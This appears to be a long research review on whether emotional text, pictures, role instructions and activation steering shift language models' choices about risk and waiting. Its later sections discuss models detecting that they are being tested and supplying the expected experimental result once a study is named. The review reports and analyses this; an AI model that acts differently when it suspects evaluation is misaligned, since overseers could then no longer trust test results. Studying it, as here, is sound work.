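The model's confused response is understandable. Experiments with people also use hypothetical money, including the one in Afghanistan. But a person has waited for money before and will do so again. Her answer predicts what she would do, and an experimenter with enough money could check it by offering real payments.

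A model's answer has no corresponding real choice. The model can't spend 50 dollars tonight, and waiting a month makes no difference to a program whose weights don't change and whose conversation has ended. Paying the amounts it chooses into an account wouldn't fix this unless the money mattered to the model in some way. There may therefore be no fact about what the model would choose if the payment were real, which is a more basic problem than careless answers or a lack of incentives.

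Asking the model to choose for a user avoids much of this difficulty. The user can receive the money and has to wait for it, and the answer predicts what the model will do when someone gives it a budget, which a researcher can observe. Marks and Vollberg mention that the trading platform Robinhood already lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. But the answer then depends on what the model assumes about the user. A rate of about 5 percent a year, like GPT-5's, could be an estimate of what the user would earn by investing the money.

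Fish and colleagues also told models to follow a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 percent, on the user's behalf. Every model they tested this way followed the instruction at least 94 percent of the time. This shows that the models can do the arithmetic, so their default rates aren't just miscalculations, and that a sentence in the prompt can easily replace those defaults.

A third approach is to ask the model to answer as an imagined person. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user, without reasoning first, *k* on the questionnaire rose by a factor of about 1.6. In the human research, *k* was about 1.9 times as high in heroin patients as in the control group, so the imitation looks fairly good.

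With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B instead chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions, explaining that waiting might help it stay focused on recovery. In one case, the character chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars it could have had immediately. The model had apparently drawn on stories about people overcoming addiction. A researcher can learn from these answers what the model associates with heroin users, but they are poor evidence about the time preferences of either the model or heroin users.

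Even an instruction to answer as an AI gives the model a role to play. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini favoured later payments when told to act as an AI or as a finance minister. The researchers conclude that these models regard themselves as future-oriented. A simpler explanation is that people often write about both AI systems and finance ministers as long-term planners.

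### Imitation and disposition

One could conclude that a model's answers are only imitation. Its training text contains many explanations of why someone took the money now or decided to wait, and the model produces whichever one suits the speaker the prompt implies. This would explain the misplaced worry about inflation and the heroin user who waits for nothing. It would also explain why the answers change so much between tasks, since a questionnaire and an investment problem imply different speakers.

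The alternative is to treat a preference as a stable disposition to make certain choices, wherever it came from. People also learn attitudes to money from parents and books, and we still treat those attitudes as real. Fish and colleagues take roughly this view when they interpret coherent choices as a meaningful sign of a model's preferences. For someone who lets a model manage a budget, the disposition is what matters, even if it began as imitation.

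These views can be compatible, because a model could imitate the same careful adviser every time. The remaining disagreement is about how widely the disposition applies. If GPT-5 showed the same 5 percent discount rate when planning a pension, comparing loans and spending a company's money, it would be reasonable to call that its time preference when acting for others. A rate that appeared only in questions about taking 100 dollars now or more later would only describe how GPT-5 answers those questions.

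Fish and colleagues found some evidence that dispositions can extend beyond one task. Models from companies whose systems favoured equal pay over efficiency in a work-assignment task also tended to have a stronger liberal slant in a separate study of political bias. They leave open whether the interest rates a model applies also carry over to other tasks. Until that is known, an experimenter could reasonably claim that a story changed the rate GPT-5 applies to a user's money in a particular kind of question. The same claim about Qwen3-4B would be much weaker, because its apparent discount rate changes sevenfold between two ways of asking, even without a story.

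## What happened when emotional text came before the choice

Zheng's May 2026 experiment is the closest to recall priming with people. Eight GPT models described what a picture brought to mind and then chose between a stock and a bond. They chose the stock more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, although their estimates of the stock's chances barely changed.

### A picture, a recollection and a stock

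Each model played 100 rounds of six choices between a bond and a stock, for 4,800 choices in all. The bond always paid 3 dollars, and the stock either gained or lost 10 dollars. At the start of each round, a computer randomly made the stock good, with a 75 percent chance of the gain, or bad, with a 25 percent chance. The model was shown the stock's result after every choice, so evidence about which kind it was built up over the round. The money was hypothetical.

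If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, the chance of a gain is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and the stock's average payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when *p* is above 0.8. After *n* payouts, *k* of them gains, the correct value of *p* is 1/(1 + 3^(n−2k)), which is 0.75 when gains are one ahead of losses and 0.9 when they are two ahead. A player therefore gets the highest average payoff by choosing the stock only when gains are at least two ahead. That strategy chooses the stock about 21 percent of the time, while the models chose it 46 percent of the time.

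A new picture came before each choice. Ten volunteers had rated every picture from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The models were told that the pictures had no connection to the investment. They chose the stock a little under 40 percent of the time after the most unpleasant pictures, such as a murder scene, and about 52 percent of the time after the most pleasant ones. By the payoff standard, the unpleasant pictures slightly improved the models' choices, because the models were taking too many risks to begin with.

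Zheng's headline figure is larger, at 16.8 percentage points. It comes from a regression that sorts the pictures into ten equal groups by pleasantness and adjusts for the model's earlier answers and earnings. Each step up in pleasantness raised stock choice by 1.68 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 2.1), and Zheng multiplies this by ten. The top group is only nine steps above the bottom one, so about 15 points would be a fairer figure. The confidence interval also describes these eight models better than models in general. When Zheng accounted for all the choices coming from eight models, the t-statistic fell from 7.15 to about 3, which is still significant.

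Compared with neutral pictures of things like chairs and lamps, pleasant pictures raised stock choice by 5.1 points and unpleasant ones lowered it by 6.2, though both estimates are only just significant.

Greater randomness doesn't explain the result well. If pleasant pictures had only made the models' choices more random, stock choice should have risen when the stock was probably bad and fallen when it was probably good. Instead, the effect was 1.4 points per step in both situations.

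### Did the pictures change expectations?

A model might choose the stock more often because it has become more tolerant of risk or because it expects the stock to do better. Zheng tried to separate these explanations by asking the models for the probability that the stock was good. The pictures had almost no effect on the answers (0.03 percentage points per step, t = 0.68), which stayed close to the correct values. Zheng concludes that the pictures changed how the models turned a given belief into a choice.

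The order of the questions weakens this conclusion. In the main experiment, the models stated their probability only after they had made the choice and seen what the stock paid, so the picture was further back in the conversation and they had new evidence to consider. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the recollection, the pictures had a small but statistically significant effect on it. They still affected choices much more than beliefs, but some of the effect on choices may have come through a change in expectations that faded before the main experiment measured it.

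The pictures also don't explain the whole gap between what the models believed and what they chose. When Zheng ran a version without pictures, the models still chose the stock far more often than their own probabilities justified, even when the prompt told them to use their stated probability as the only input. Zheng presents the money the models lost by departing from their beliefs as a cost of irrelevant pictures, but part of it must come from a general tendency to pick the stock.

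### What the models recalled

The recollections seem to have mattered more than the pictures. Zheng used a program to score how positive each recollection was. Once the regression included this score, the picture's rating no longer had a significant effect.

The models saw many of the pictures repeatedly, so Zheng could also compare different recollections of the same picture. Each one-unit increase in a recollection's score was associated with a 4.0-point rise in stock choice (t = 3.17). The relationship was clear for pleasant pictures (6.9 points) but not significant for unpleasant ones (1.6 points).

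In this respect the experiment resembles recall priming with people, where the question matters because of what it brings to mind. But the computer randomised only the pictures, and the models wrote the recollections themselves. A model may write a more cheerful recollection because the round has been going well, and then choose the stock for the same reason. Zheng adjusts for earnings and previous answers, which removes some of this problem but perhaps not all. A researcher could remove the rest by replacing each recollection with a randomly chosen one that the same model wrote about the same picture in another round.

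Some recollections also contained information relevant to investing, which could have affected the choice separately from mood. For example, after seeing a picture of a joyful man in front of a pile of money, one model recalled how well Apple's shares had done. If such information explained the whole effect, only financial pictures should have raised stock choice. Financial pictures raised it by 2.2 points per step, but the other four topics, which included sport and the weather, also raised it, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

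### The newer models barely responded

The average hides large differences between models, and between moments when a model was more and less sure of its probability estimate.

| Choices included | Rise in stock choice per step up in pleasantness |
|---|---|
| All eight models | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 models | 0.3 points |
| Model's confidence in the lowest quarter | 3.0 points |
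| All other confidence levels | 1.1 points |

Over ten steps, the effect is about 24 points for the older models and about 3 for the GPT-5.4 models. If the errors for the two groups are independent, the published figures imply a standard error of about 3.4 points on the GPT-5.4 estimate. Zheng describes these models as less affected but not immune, though the data are equally compatible with no effect.

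The GPT-5.4 models, from March 2026, are the newest in any of the experiments discussed here. The 16.8 points are an average over five models that responded strongly and three that hardly did, and the average is weak evidence of what a current model would do. Zheng found similar results with Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but those are older models too.

### Training on good news and bad news

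The versions of GPT-4o-mini that Zheng trained on invented texts played the same game. The one trained on good financial news chose the stock 59 percent of the time, and the one trained on bad financial news chose it 34 percent of the time. The version trained on positive restaurant reviews chose it 51 percent of the time, and the one trained on negative reviews chose it 42 percent of the time.

The smaller gap is more interesting because a story about a disappointing dinner has no bearing on the stock market, whereas thousands of stories about thriving companies might simply teach a model that stocks make money.

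OpenAI didn't allow pictures with fine-tuned models, so these versions read a short news story or review before each choice. A positive text raised stock choice by about 20 points in the versions trained on negative material and by about 41 points in those trained on positive material. Both effects are larger than the pictures' average effect across the eight models. The positively trained versions also took more risk in five other tests that had no text beforehand. These included asking the model whether it liked risk and having it divide money between a share fund and government bonds.

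Zheng's next test suggests that the training changed how the model interprets news, which could explain these results without a lasting change in risk attitude. The four versions judged whether real news headlines were good for the company's share price, and Zheng scored each answer as 1 for good, 0 for uncertain and −1 for bad. On the same headlines, the version trained on good financial news averaged 0.20 and the one trained on bad financial news averaged −0.41. The versions trained on restaurant reviews also differed, averaging −0.08 for good reviews and −0.33 for bad ones.

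Training had therefore changed how the models interpreted facts. A model that assigns higher probabilities to good outcomes will take more gambles even if its attitude to risk is the same. Zheng suggests that positive reviews also raised the model's estimate of the probability that the stock was good. Because only one model was trained on each set of texts, some of the 9-point gap could be due to chance.

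### Instructions to be afraid or angry

Tak and colleagues used a much blunter prime. They told the model to pretend to be a person feeling a particular emotion and gave it statements to express, such as that it did not feel safe. The model then chose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble whose average payout was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower. For example, it might choose between a guaranteed 20 dollars and a 40 percent chance of 55 dollars, which is worth 22 dollars on average.

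Qwen3-4B followed expected value when it reasoned without an emotion in the prompt. It almost never gambled when the prompt told it to be afraid, and toning the wording down to mild fear made little difference. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, sometimes even when the gamble was worth less.

Tak and colleagues describe the fear effect as extreme by human standards. The choices between sure sums and gambles can't show that, because no gamble had an average payout more than 15 percent above the sure sum. The median participant in Dohmen and colleagues' experiment valued a lottery with an average payout of 150 euros at only 80 euros. Someone that cautious would have refused every gamble in the set even without being frightened first.

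The researchers' test with losses is more convincing. They offered the model coin flips in which it could win or lose amounts between 5 and 14 dollars. When fear text came before the choice, Qwen3-4B rejected every bet, including one with equal chances of winning 14 dollars and losing 5. People usually give losses about twice the weight of gains, and most would accept that bet.

Activation steering produced smaller shifts. Adding a fear vector to Qwen3-4B's activations made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the gambles improved. The researchers summarised its caution by assuming it valued *x* dollars at *x*^ρ, where ρ = 1 means each dollar counts equally and a lower ρ means more caution. As they strengthened the vector, ρ fell from about 0.95 to about 0.8.

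A subject with exponent ρ values a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars the same as a certain 100 × 0.5^(1/ρ) dollars, which is 48 dollars at ρ = 0.95 and 42 dollars at ρ = 0.8. (This leaves out a change in how the model weighed probabilities, which the researchers estimated separately.) Dohmen and colleagues' median participant would have accepted about 27 dollars in place of the same gamble. At least by this measure, even a strongly steered Qwen3-4B was more willing to take risks than a typical person in an ordinary mood. Its weighting of losses relative to gains rose from about 1 to about 1.5, which is also below the usual human figure.

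Very strong steering made the model less responsive to the value of the gamble, so its choices were less informative about its attitude to risk.

Sadness sometimes had opposite effects depending on whether it was induced by prompting or by steering. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. Telling the model to be sad made it favor the known odds somewhat more, while steering it toward sadness made it favor them less. The effects were also opposite when they asked how much it would pay for objects like a mug. It offered $7.89 on average with no emotion, $7.44 when the prompt told it to be sad, and $9.95 under steering.

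The comparison between prompting and steering also varied across models. Qwen3-8B, like the smaller Qwen3-4B, almost never gambled when the prompt told it to be afraid. But in the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, prompting sometimes gave cleaner results than steering.

### A hundred cards

In Ho and colleagues' experiment (July 2026), the model read an emotional scene that didn't name any emotion, then made 100 choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game from psychology. Each card from decks A and B pays 100 dollars and each card from C and D pays 50, but A and B carry such large penalties that they lose money in the long run. Players have to learn this as they play. Their score is the number of cards they take from C and D minus the number from A and B.

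Ho and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each with three kinds of software around it. The simplest showed the model a record of past results, another had it write some reasoning before each choice, and the third had it keep notes on strategy. On average, happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety had no significant effect on scores in the game. The human study that the researchers followed had found that happy people improved faster early in the game, but the models showed no such pattern.

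This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because each setting had only 18 games per emotion. With samples that small, a difference between two emotions would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect in any one setting.

Anger changed how some models explored. With the simplest software, it reduced how many different decks they tried in the first ten rounds by 0.85 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Qwen2.5-7B. It increased that number by 0.33 standard deviations in GPT-oss-20b and 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B, but with 18 games neither increase would count as significant.

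The researchers also recorded when a model first took three cards in a row from the same deck. Anger made Qwen2.5-7B do this about 11 rounds earlier (p = 0.0003) and GPT-oss-20b do it 0.85 standard deviations later. The Qwen result is strong enough to take seriously even though the researchers looked at a dozen combinations of model and software. Together, the results suggest that the same emotion can push different models in opposite directions, so an average effect near zero doesn't necessarily mean that no model responded.

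None of this amounts to a change in risk attitude, since settling early on a deck can be cautious if the deck is C or reckless if it is B. The score is also a poor measure of risk attitude, because learning which decks lose money raises it regardless of how the player feels about risk. A player's choice between A and B, or between C and D, would be a better measure, because A and C have frequent small penalties, whereas B and D have rare large ones.

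Ho and colleagues also report that anger made models less sensitive to penalties. After a bad first 20 rounds, angry agents that kept notes tended to recover less in the next 20 than neutral ones. The difference was significant only for GPT-oss-20b, one of the four models, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to test further.

### Questions with right answers

Emotional text could also change choices about money by making a model generally worse at thinking, but Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from six standard tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and everyday social situations. Before the questions, they put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise.

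In most cases accuracy hardly changed. It varied more on social questions, where a person's feelings might affect the answer. Replacing "I am afraid" with "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference on medical questions. In a smaller check on 219 medical questions with Qwen3-14B, sentences written by people had broadly similar effects to sentences written by GPT-4o.

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. If an emotional sentence turned 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong and another 5 percent from wrong to right, accuracy wouldn't change. This probably happened to some extent. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to pick the emotion for each question, and it improved accuracy more reliably than fixed emotions did on average, which could only happen if some answers depended on the sentence. But they compared the emotional sentences with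 no sentence at all, so the changes may not have been due to the emotion.

More importantly, a mathematics problem has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the user's mood. There is no such answer when choosing between a sure 20 dollars and a slightly better gamble, or between 50 dollars now and 80 dollars later. A model could get the same mathematics score whatever the user's mood and still give different advice about money as that mood changed.

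### Older experiments

Coda-Forno and colleagues tried this in 2023 on much earlier models. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the anxious stories in that study made the models give more biased answers and also explore more in a game with two slot machines of unknown quality. This result is again about exploration and not directly about risk attitude.

*Risk and prosocial behavioural cues elicit human-like response patterns from AI chatbots* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) gave ChatGPT emotional scenarios and then asked it about investments and helping others. GPT-4's answers differed between positive, negative and neutral scenarios, and GPT-3.5's differed less. The more capable model reacted more in this experiment but less in Zheng's, so better models do not always react less to emotional text.

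### Why the results differ

The largest effect, in Qwen3-4B, came from prompts that told the model to act as if it felt the emotion. Zhao and colleagues' sentences mentioned emotion just as explicitly, but they described the user's feelings and gave the model no reason to answer differently. Whether the prompt asks the model to act on the emotion therefore seems to matter more than how openly the text mentions it.

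This can't explain why Zheng's results differ from those of Ho and colleagues. Zheng told the models to ignore the pictures, but the older ones responded to them anyway. Ho and colleagues put the scene in the conversation as the model's own account of how it felt, which should be a stronger prime, and found no average effect.

The results may differ partly because Zheng showed a new picture before every choice, while Ho and colleagues gave one scene before a hundred choices. By round 50, the model had dozens of wins and losses in its context, which were more relevant to the next card than the scene was. Ho and colleagues looked most closely at the first 40 rounds for a similar reason. Sample size also matters, because thousands of choices can reveal a shift that would not show up in 18 games.

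Model size doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Zheng tested full-sized and smaller versions of both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so the contrast between generations isn't just a contrast between large and small models. In the card game, anger changed exploration in opposite directions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost the same size.

Zheng attributes the weaker effect in GPT-5.4 models to better reasoning, although those models also differ from the older ones in their training. Tak and colleagues, however, found that models with reasoning switched on reproduced the expected effects of emotion more closely. These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly helps a model follow the prompt. A model that reasons well would then ignore a picture when told it is irrelevant, and refuse gambles when told to be afraid.

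Steering complicates that account because it gives the model no instruction to follow. When Tak and colleagues added the fear vector to Qwen3-4B only during its reasoning, not its final answer, its choices shifted about as much as when they steered it throughout. So reasoning can also carry an emotional influence into the answer without an instruction to do so. A direct test would run one model with and without reasoning, giving it an instruction to be afraid in some runs and an unrelated frightening story in others.

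### Sadness and waiting

The evidence on time preference is much thinner than the evidence on risk. Neither Zheng, Ho and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues offered choices between earlier and later payments. The Iowa Gambling Task sets quick gains against long-run losses, but every payoff arrives during the game, without a wait. The disaster scenario that moved DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini toward immediate rewards also changed which choice was sensible. The main remaining evidence is a test of sadness by Tak and colleagues.

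The researchers chose sadness because of the claim that it makes people impatient, and they induced it either by instruction or by steering. They tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each with and without reasoning, as well as two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo3-7B. A typical question offered a choice between 11 dollars today and 25 dollars in a week.

They don't conclude that sadness made the models impatient. In their appendix, they plot how often each model waited against the premium it would receive per day of waiting. A sensible subject should wait more often as this premium rises, but the models didn't consistently do so with sadness induced. The relationship was often weaker in Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B than in the Llama models, and sometimes it wasn't steadily upward.

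This baseline makes the effect of sadness very hard to interpret. In the fitted equation for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, a longer delay made the later payment *more* attractive. Suppose each day of delay adds 0.02 to the expression that determines the model's choice, and everything else in the expression cancels out. For a delay of 60 days, the expression equals 1.2, and the model waits 77 percent of the time. If a sad prompt makes the model ignore the delay, the expression drops to zero and the model waits 50 percent of the time. The model has only stopped treating a delay as a benefit, but the percentages alone would suggest that sadness had made it much less patient.

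Qwen3-8B is a better subject because its required premium rose with the length of the delay. But switching its reasoning on or off also changed that premium, even without any sad text, so a result from one setting might not hold in the other.

The questions also mixed two kinds of impatience, since the earlier payment came today in some and in two or four weeks in others. The human experiments by Lerner, Li and Weber suggest that sadness mainly makes people want something immediately, which would affect only the questions that offer a payment today. Tak and colleagues' equation includes the length of the delay but not whether the earlier payment is immediate. Analysing the two kinds of question separately would better test the claim about sadness, at least in Qwen3-8B.

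Tak and colleagues give an example of fear from Qwen3-8B, which had to choose between 100 dollars today and 105 dollars tomorrow. Without an emotion, it answered that it was indifferent. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it chose the 100 dollars and gave the reason that immediate money would feel safer. It also answered with the 100 dollars under strong steering, but only after its reasoning lost track of the question and repeatedly turned to which option was *worse*. If it was answering that question instead, its answer implies a preference for waiting, although a count of the answers would still record it as impatient.

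## Emotion, instruction or association as explanations of a shift

When Qwen3-8B chose 100 dollars today over 105 dollars tomorrow, its written reasoning began with a statement that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human. The reasoning then turned to what such a person would do, and at one point included the possibility that fear might be a reason to wait. The answer shifted, but this probably doesn't satisfy the second premise of the inference, that the prime acts through its emotional character rather than its other features.

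A model might also answer differently because it is following an instruction, has learned how such experiments usually turn out, or has inferred something about the person asking. The story's subject matter might carry over into the answer, or the longer prompt alone might change it. Each of these explanations implies at least one result that an emotional effect does not.

### Acting afraid on request

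Tak and colleagues illustrate compliance with the example of a model choosing between a sure $5 and a 10 percent chance of $100. The model calculates that the gamble is worth more on average but takes the sure $5, reasoning from the premise that the user wants it to show fear.

In one of their transcripts, Qwen3-4B had to say which of two actions was morally better: saving one life for certain, or taking a gamble with a 25 percent chance of saving five lives and a 75 percent chance of saving three. The gamble saves at least three people, so caution can't justify saving only one. The model correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but still chose to save one because "the user's initial instructions say to pretend to be in fear". A frightened person who understood the numbers would have taken the gamble. The model seems to have applied a rule that frightened people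 choose whatever is certain, without checking whether the gamble could turn out worse.

Qwen3-8B gave an equally odd answer when the prompt told it to be angry. Offered a choice between 20 and 30 dollars, it answered that it was indifferent because anger would make it stop caring about the choice. When the researchers instead steered its activations toward anger, it chose the 30 dollars.

These are single transcripts, and written reasoning doesn't always show what determined an answer. Compliance also can't explain why activation steering shifted Qwen3-4B's choices, or why the older GPT models in Zheng's experiment responded to pictures labelled irrelevant in the prompt. Tak and colleagues point out that emotions affect people more when the source isn't obvious, presumably because someone who knows a film has made her tense can allow for it. Compliance predicts the opposite, since a model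 can only follow a cue it has detected.

Economists face the same problem with people who want to please the experimenter. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately created demand effects in 11 standard tasks. Some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected them to invest more (or less) than they normally would. Others read a strong hint that they would be doing the researchers a favour by doing so.

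De Quidt and colleagues measured how far such hints can move answers by comparing people nudged to answer higher with people nudged to answer lower. With weak hints, the two groups differed by 0.01 standard deviations in choices about time and 0.16 in choices about risk, and neither difference was statistically significant. With strong hints, the differences were 0.35 and 0.53.

A researcher can use the same method with a frightening story, adding a hint to the story that she expects more risk-taking and a hint to a neutral text that she expects more caution. If the model is still more cautious after the frightening story, compliance is an unlikely explanation, as long as the hints are stronger than anything the story implies about her expectations. In one of de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, a small payment raised people's effort by 0.69 standard deviations. With strong hints working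 against the effect, the difference was still 0.23 standard deviations.

Choosing the right strength of hint will be harder with a language model because, as Fish and colleagues found, models follow instructions about interest rates so closely. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini chose later payments when the prompt was oriented toward the future, with no emotion involved. A strong hint could easily overwhelm the story's effect. A weak hint would be useless with Tak and colleagues' prompt, which openly tells the model to pretend, so that instruction would have to be removed first.

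These results are fairly reassuring for studies of people. A weak hint moves choices about time far too little to produce the 0.58 standard deviations that Kelley and Schmeichel reported for thoughts of death. But the people given the hint were Americans answering online, and the pressure to please may be greater in person. De Quidt and colleagues cite an experiment in Sierra Leone in which the presence of a white foreigner changed how much people gave away. The Ethiopian and Afghan experiments also relied on interviewers.

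### Supplying the published result

A model that identifies a prompt as an experiment could produce the expected result without any hint. Qwen3-4B came close to this in the transcript about saving lives, where it wrote that the user might be testing whether fear affects moral judgment.

The best evidence comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One experiment tested framing. When people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, they take the sure outcome more often if the description mentions gains, such as lives saved, than if it mentions losses. The framing effect is the difference between the shares who choose the sure outcome under the two descriptions, and it is about 0.50 in people. Bose ran the textbook scenario and an invented one, with and without naming the experiment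 in the prompt.

| Scenario | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The model almost always took the sure outcome, however the prompt described it, until the name was added and it showed the textbook effect. The same model never went along with a group's obviously wrong answer until the prompt mentioned a famous conformity experiment, and then it did so 83 percent of the time. Naming that experiment made almost no difference to two Llama models, so not all models respond this way.

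Researchers often write new scenarios so that a model can't repeat an answer from its training text. That didn't help here, since the effect was larger in the invented scenario. The model may have learned the general rule that gains and losses should produce different choices, which it can apply to any story. (Bose tested only one scenario of each type, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not mean much.)

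The left-hand column supports the opposite case. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B either didn't recognise it or didn't act on it, even when given the textbook version. A frightening story with no label might not lead a model to reproduce a known result either. *CogGym* (2026) offers some support for this. It gave models the materials from published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Open-weight models named it 0.11 percent of the time and proprietary ones 3.26 percent, and recognition didn't seem to affect how well a model's answers matched the human data. But recalling an exact title is a demanding test. A model could produce the expected shift from the common belief that fear makes people cautious, even if it had never been trained on Lerner and Keltner's work.

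Models are much better at detecting that they are in some kind of test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models could classify transcripts as tests or real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies compared, the newest model scored highest.

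Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model with this ability may not use it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, and Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. These findings are less reassuring for priming experiments than they sound, because a model that recognises a test of fear can infer whether to take 50 dollars or 80, which it couldn't infer from knowing only that the question is a test.

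Bose proposes labelling the story with the wrong emotion, though he has not yet run that experiment. This is easy to do for risk, because fear is commonly said to make people gamble less and anger to make them gamble more. A researcher could present the frightening story as part of a study of anger. The model should then gamble more if it is repeating published results, but still gamble less if the story itself affects it.

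This explanation probably doesn't account for the results of the human studies. Farmers in northern Uganda are unlikely to have read about incidental emotion, though some online workers have taken part in many similar experiments.

### What the story is about

A story about a burglary contains losses as well as fear. After reading it, a model may give more weight to the possibility of losing money, as it would after a dry report on insurance claims.

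Bose's experiment on anchoring shows how strongly unemotional content can affect a model's later answers. The model saw a number and then estimated a quantity. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the number and 1 means following it completely, gpt-oss-120B scored 0 for quantities it knew and about 0.95 for invented ones. People score about 0.49. Bose notes that using the only number available may be sensible. Still, choosing between 50 dollars now and 80 in a month is like estimating an invented quantity, because the model has no correct answer to recall.

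*Representation Without Control* (2026) raises a related worry about the realization effect, in which people take less risk after a loss they have settled than after one that exists only on paper. Only the wording of the prompt indicates to a model whether a loss is settled, so a model could reproduce the effect by reacting to that wording, without keeping anything like a mental account of its losses.

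The experiments by Johnson and Tversky and by Zheng count against a narrow version of the association explanation, because the effects extended to unrelated topics. They don't rule out a looser association, in which cheerful content of any sort brings gains to mind.

A better test would keep the events the same and change only how frightening they are. The story about footsteps on the stairs could have two openings. In one, the woman's sister, who has a key, is due home at midnight. In the other, the sister is abroad until March. The rest of the story, including the footsteps, would be identical, but only the second version would be frightening. If both versions shifted the model's choices equally, the events would explain the shift, not the fear.

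Recall-priming experiments with people have the same ambiguity. Asking a woman about a violent partner can remind her of money he has taken as well as how he made her feel, and either memory might affect her choices.

### Who seems to be asking

Suppose a user writes that someone has been following her home and then asks whether to take 50 dollars now or 80 in a month. She may need money for a taxi tonight, so a model that recommends the 50 dollars could be responding to her circumstances without any change in its own attitude to waiting.

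Gui and Toubia (2023) show in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a model readily fills in details that a prompt leaves out. They asked gpt-4o-mini to act as a customer in a grocery store and varied only the price of a product. When the price was higher, the model also assumed that the customer had paid more last time, that rival products cost more and that the product would take longer to expire. These guesses are reasonable in ordinary life, where prices tend to move together, but they confound the experiment because the price was meant to be the only thing that changed.

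Among about 1,000 Americans who answered a similar survey on 40 products, fewer people bought as the price rose. The model's simulated customers bought most at middling prices and less when the product was cheap. Random assignment protects against this problem with people because the question they get doesn't change their bank balance or their memory of last week's prices. But the model infers everything about a simulated customer from the prompt, so changing the question can change those details too.

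Stating the missing facts, for example that the user has savings and is now safe at home, could fix this but can also create a new problem. When Gui and Toubia told the model what a rival drink cost, its simulated customers decided by comparing prices, buying Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refusing it otherwise. A prompt that mentions savings might similarly lead the model to answer a question about patience based on the savings.

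Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price is random. This reduced the error in predicting people's purchases by between 1 and more than 60 percent, depending on the model. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, which may account for some of the improvement. In a priming experiment, explaining the design could do more harm than good, since Bose's results show what can happen when a model can identify the effect the researcher is looking for. Gui and Toubia want accurate predictions about people, so they can accept a model that uses information about experiments, but this would make it harder to tell whether the story affected the model.

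Changing who receives the money would avoid most of this. The frightened user could ask once about her own 50 dollars and once about money belonging to a colleague who is on holiday. If the recommendation shifts only when the money is hers, the model is probably responding to her needs, but her needs can't explain an equal shift in both cases.

Models may not be very good at such inferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, even the models that responded well to prompts about the future only partly adjusted their choices to the identity and location of the person concerned. Where a model does adjust, the result may be good advice, and it would be odd to train a model to ignore that a user is in danger. Some commercial models became more willing to endorse quitting a job when the user was emotional, which is harder to defend because distress rarely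 reduces a person's need for a salary.

In people, the equivalent is a prime that changes what they believe about their own situation, as the violence questions in Ethiopia may have done.

### Length, style and layout

Adding a story to a prompt makes it longer, puts more text between the instructions and the question, and makes the prompt look less like an exam. Any of these differences might change the model's answer.

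Wording can shift a model's answers. Bose discusses a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models, in which the choice of wording created more uncertainty than chance variation for most of the biases. Many effects that were significant when the analysis counted individual runs became unclear when it compared different wordings. The author of a text also matters. When Li and colleagues had models judge transcripts of real use, 11 percent of the variation in scores depended on which model had written the replies, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies the most natural. A researcher who compares frightening stories written by GPT-4 with neutral texts from an encyclopedia is therefore comparing authors as well as emotional content.

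Layout has already confounded research on whether models recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. The apparent awareness of being tested was largely a reaction to formatting. Similarly, if an experiment compares a frightening story with a bare price list, formatting rather than emotion could explain a shift in the model's choices.

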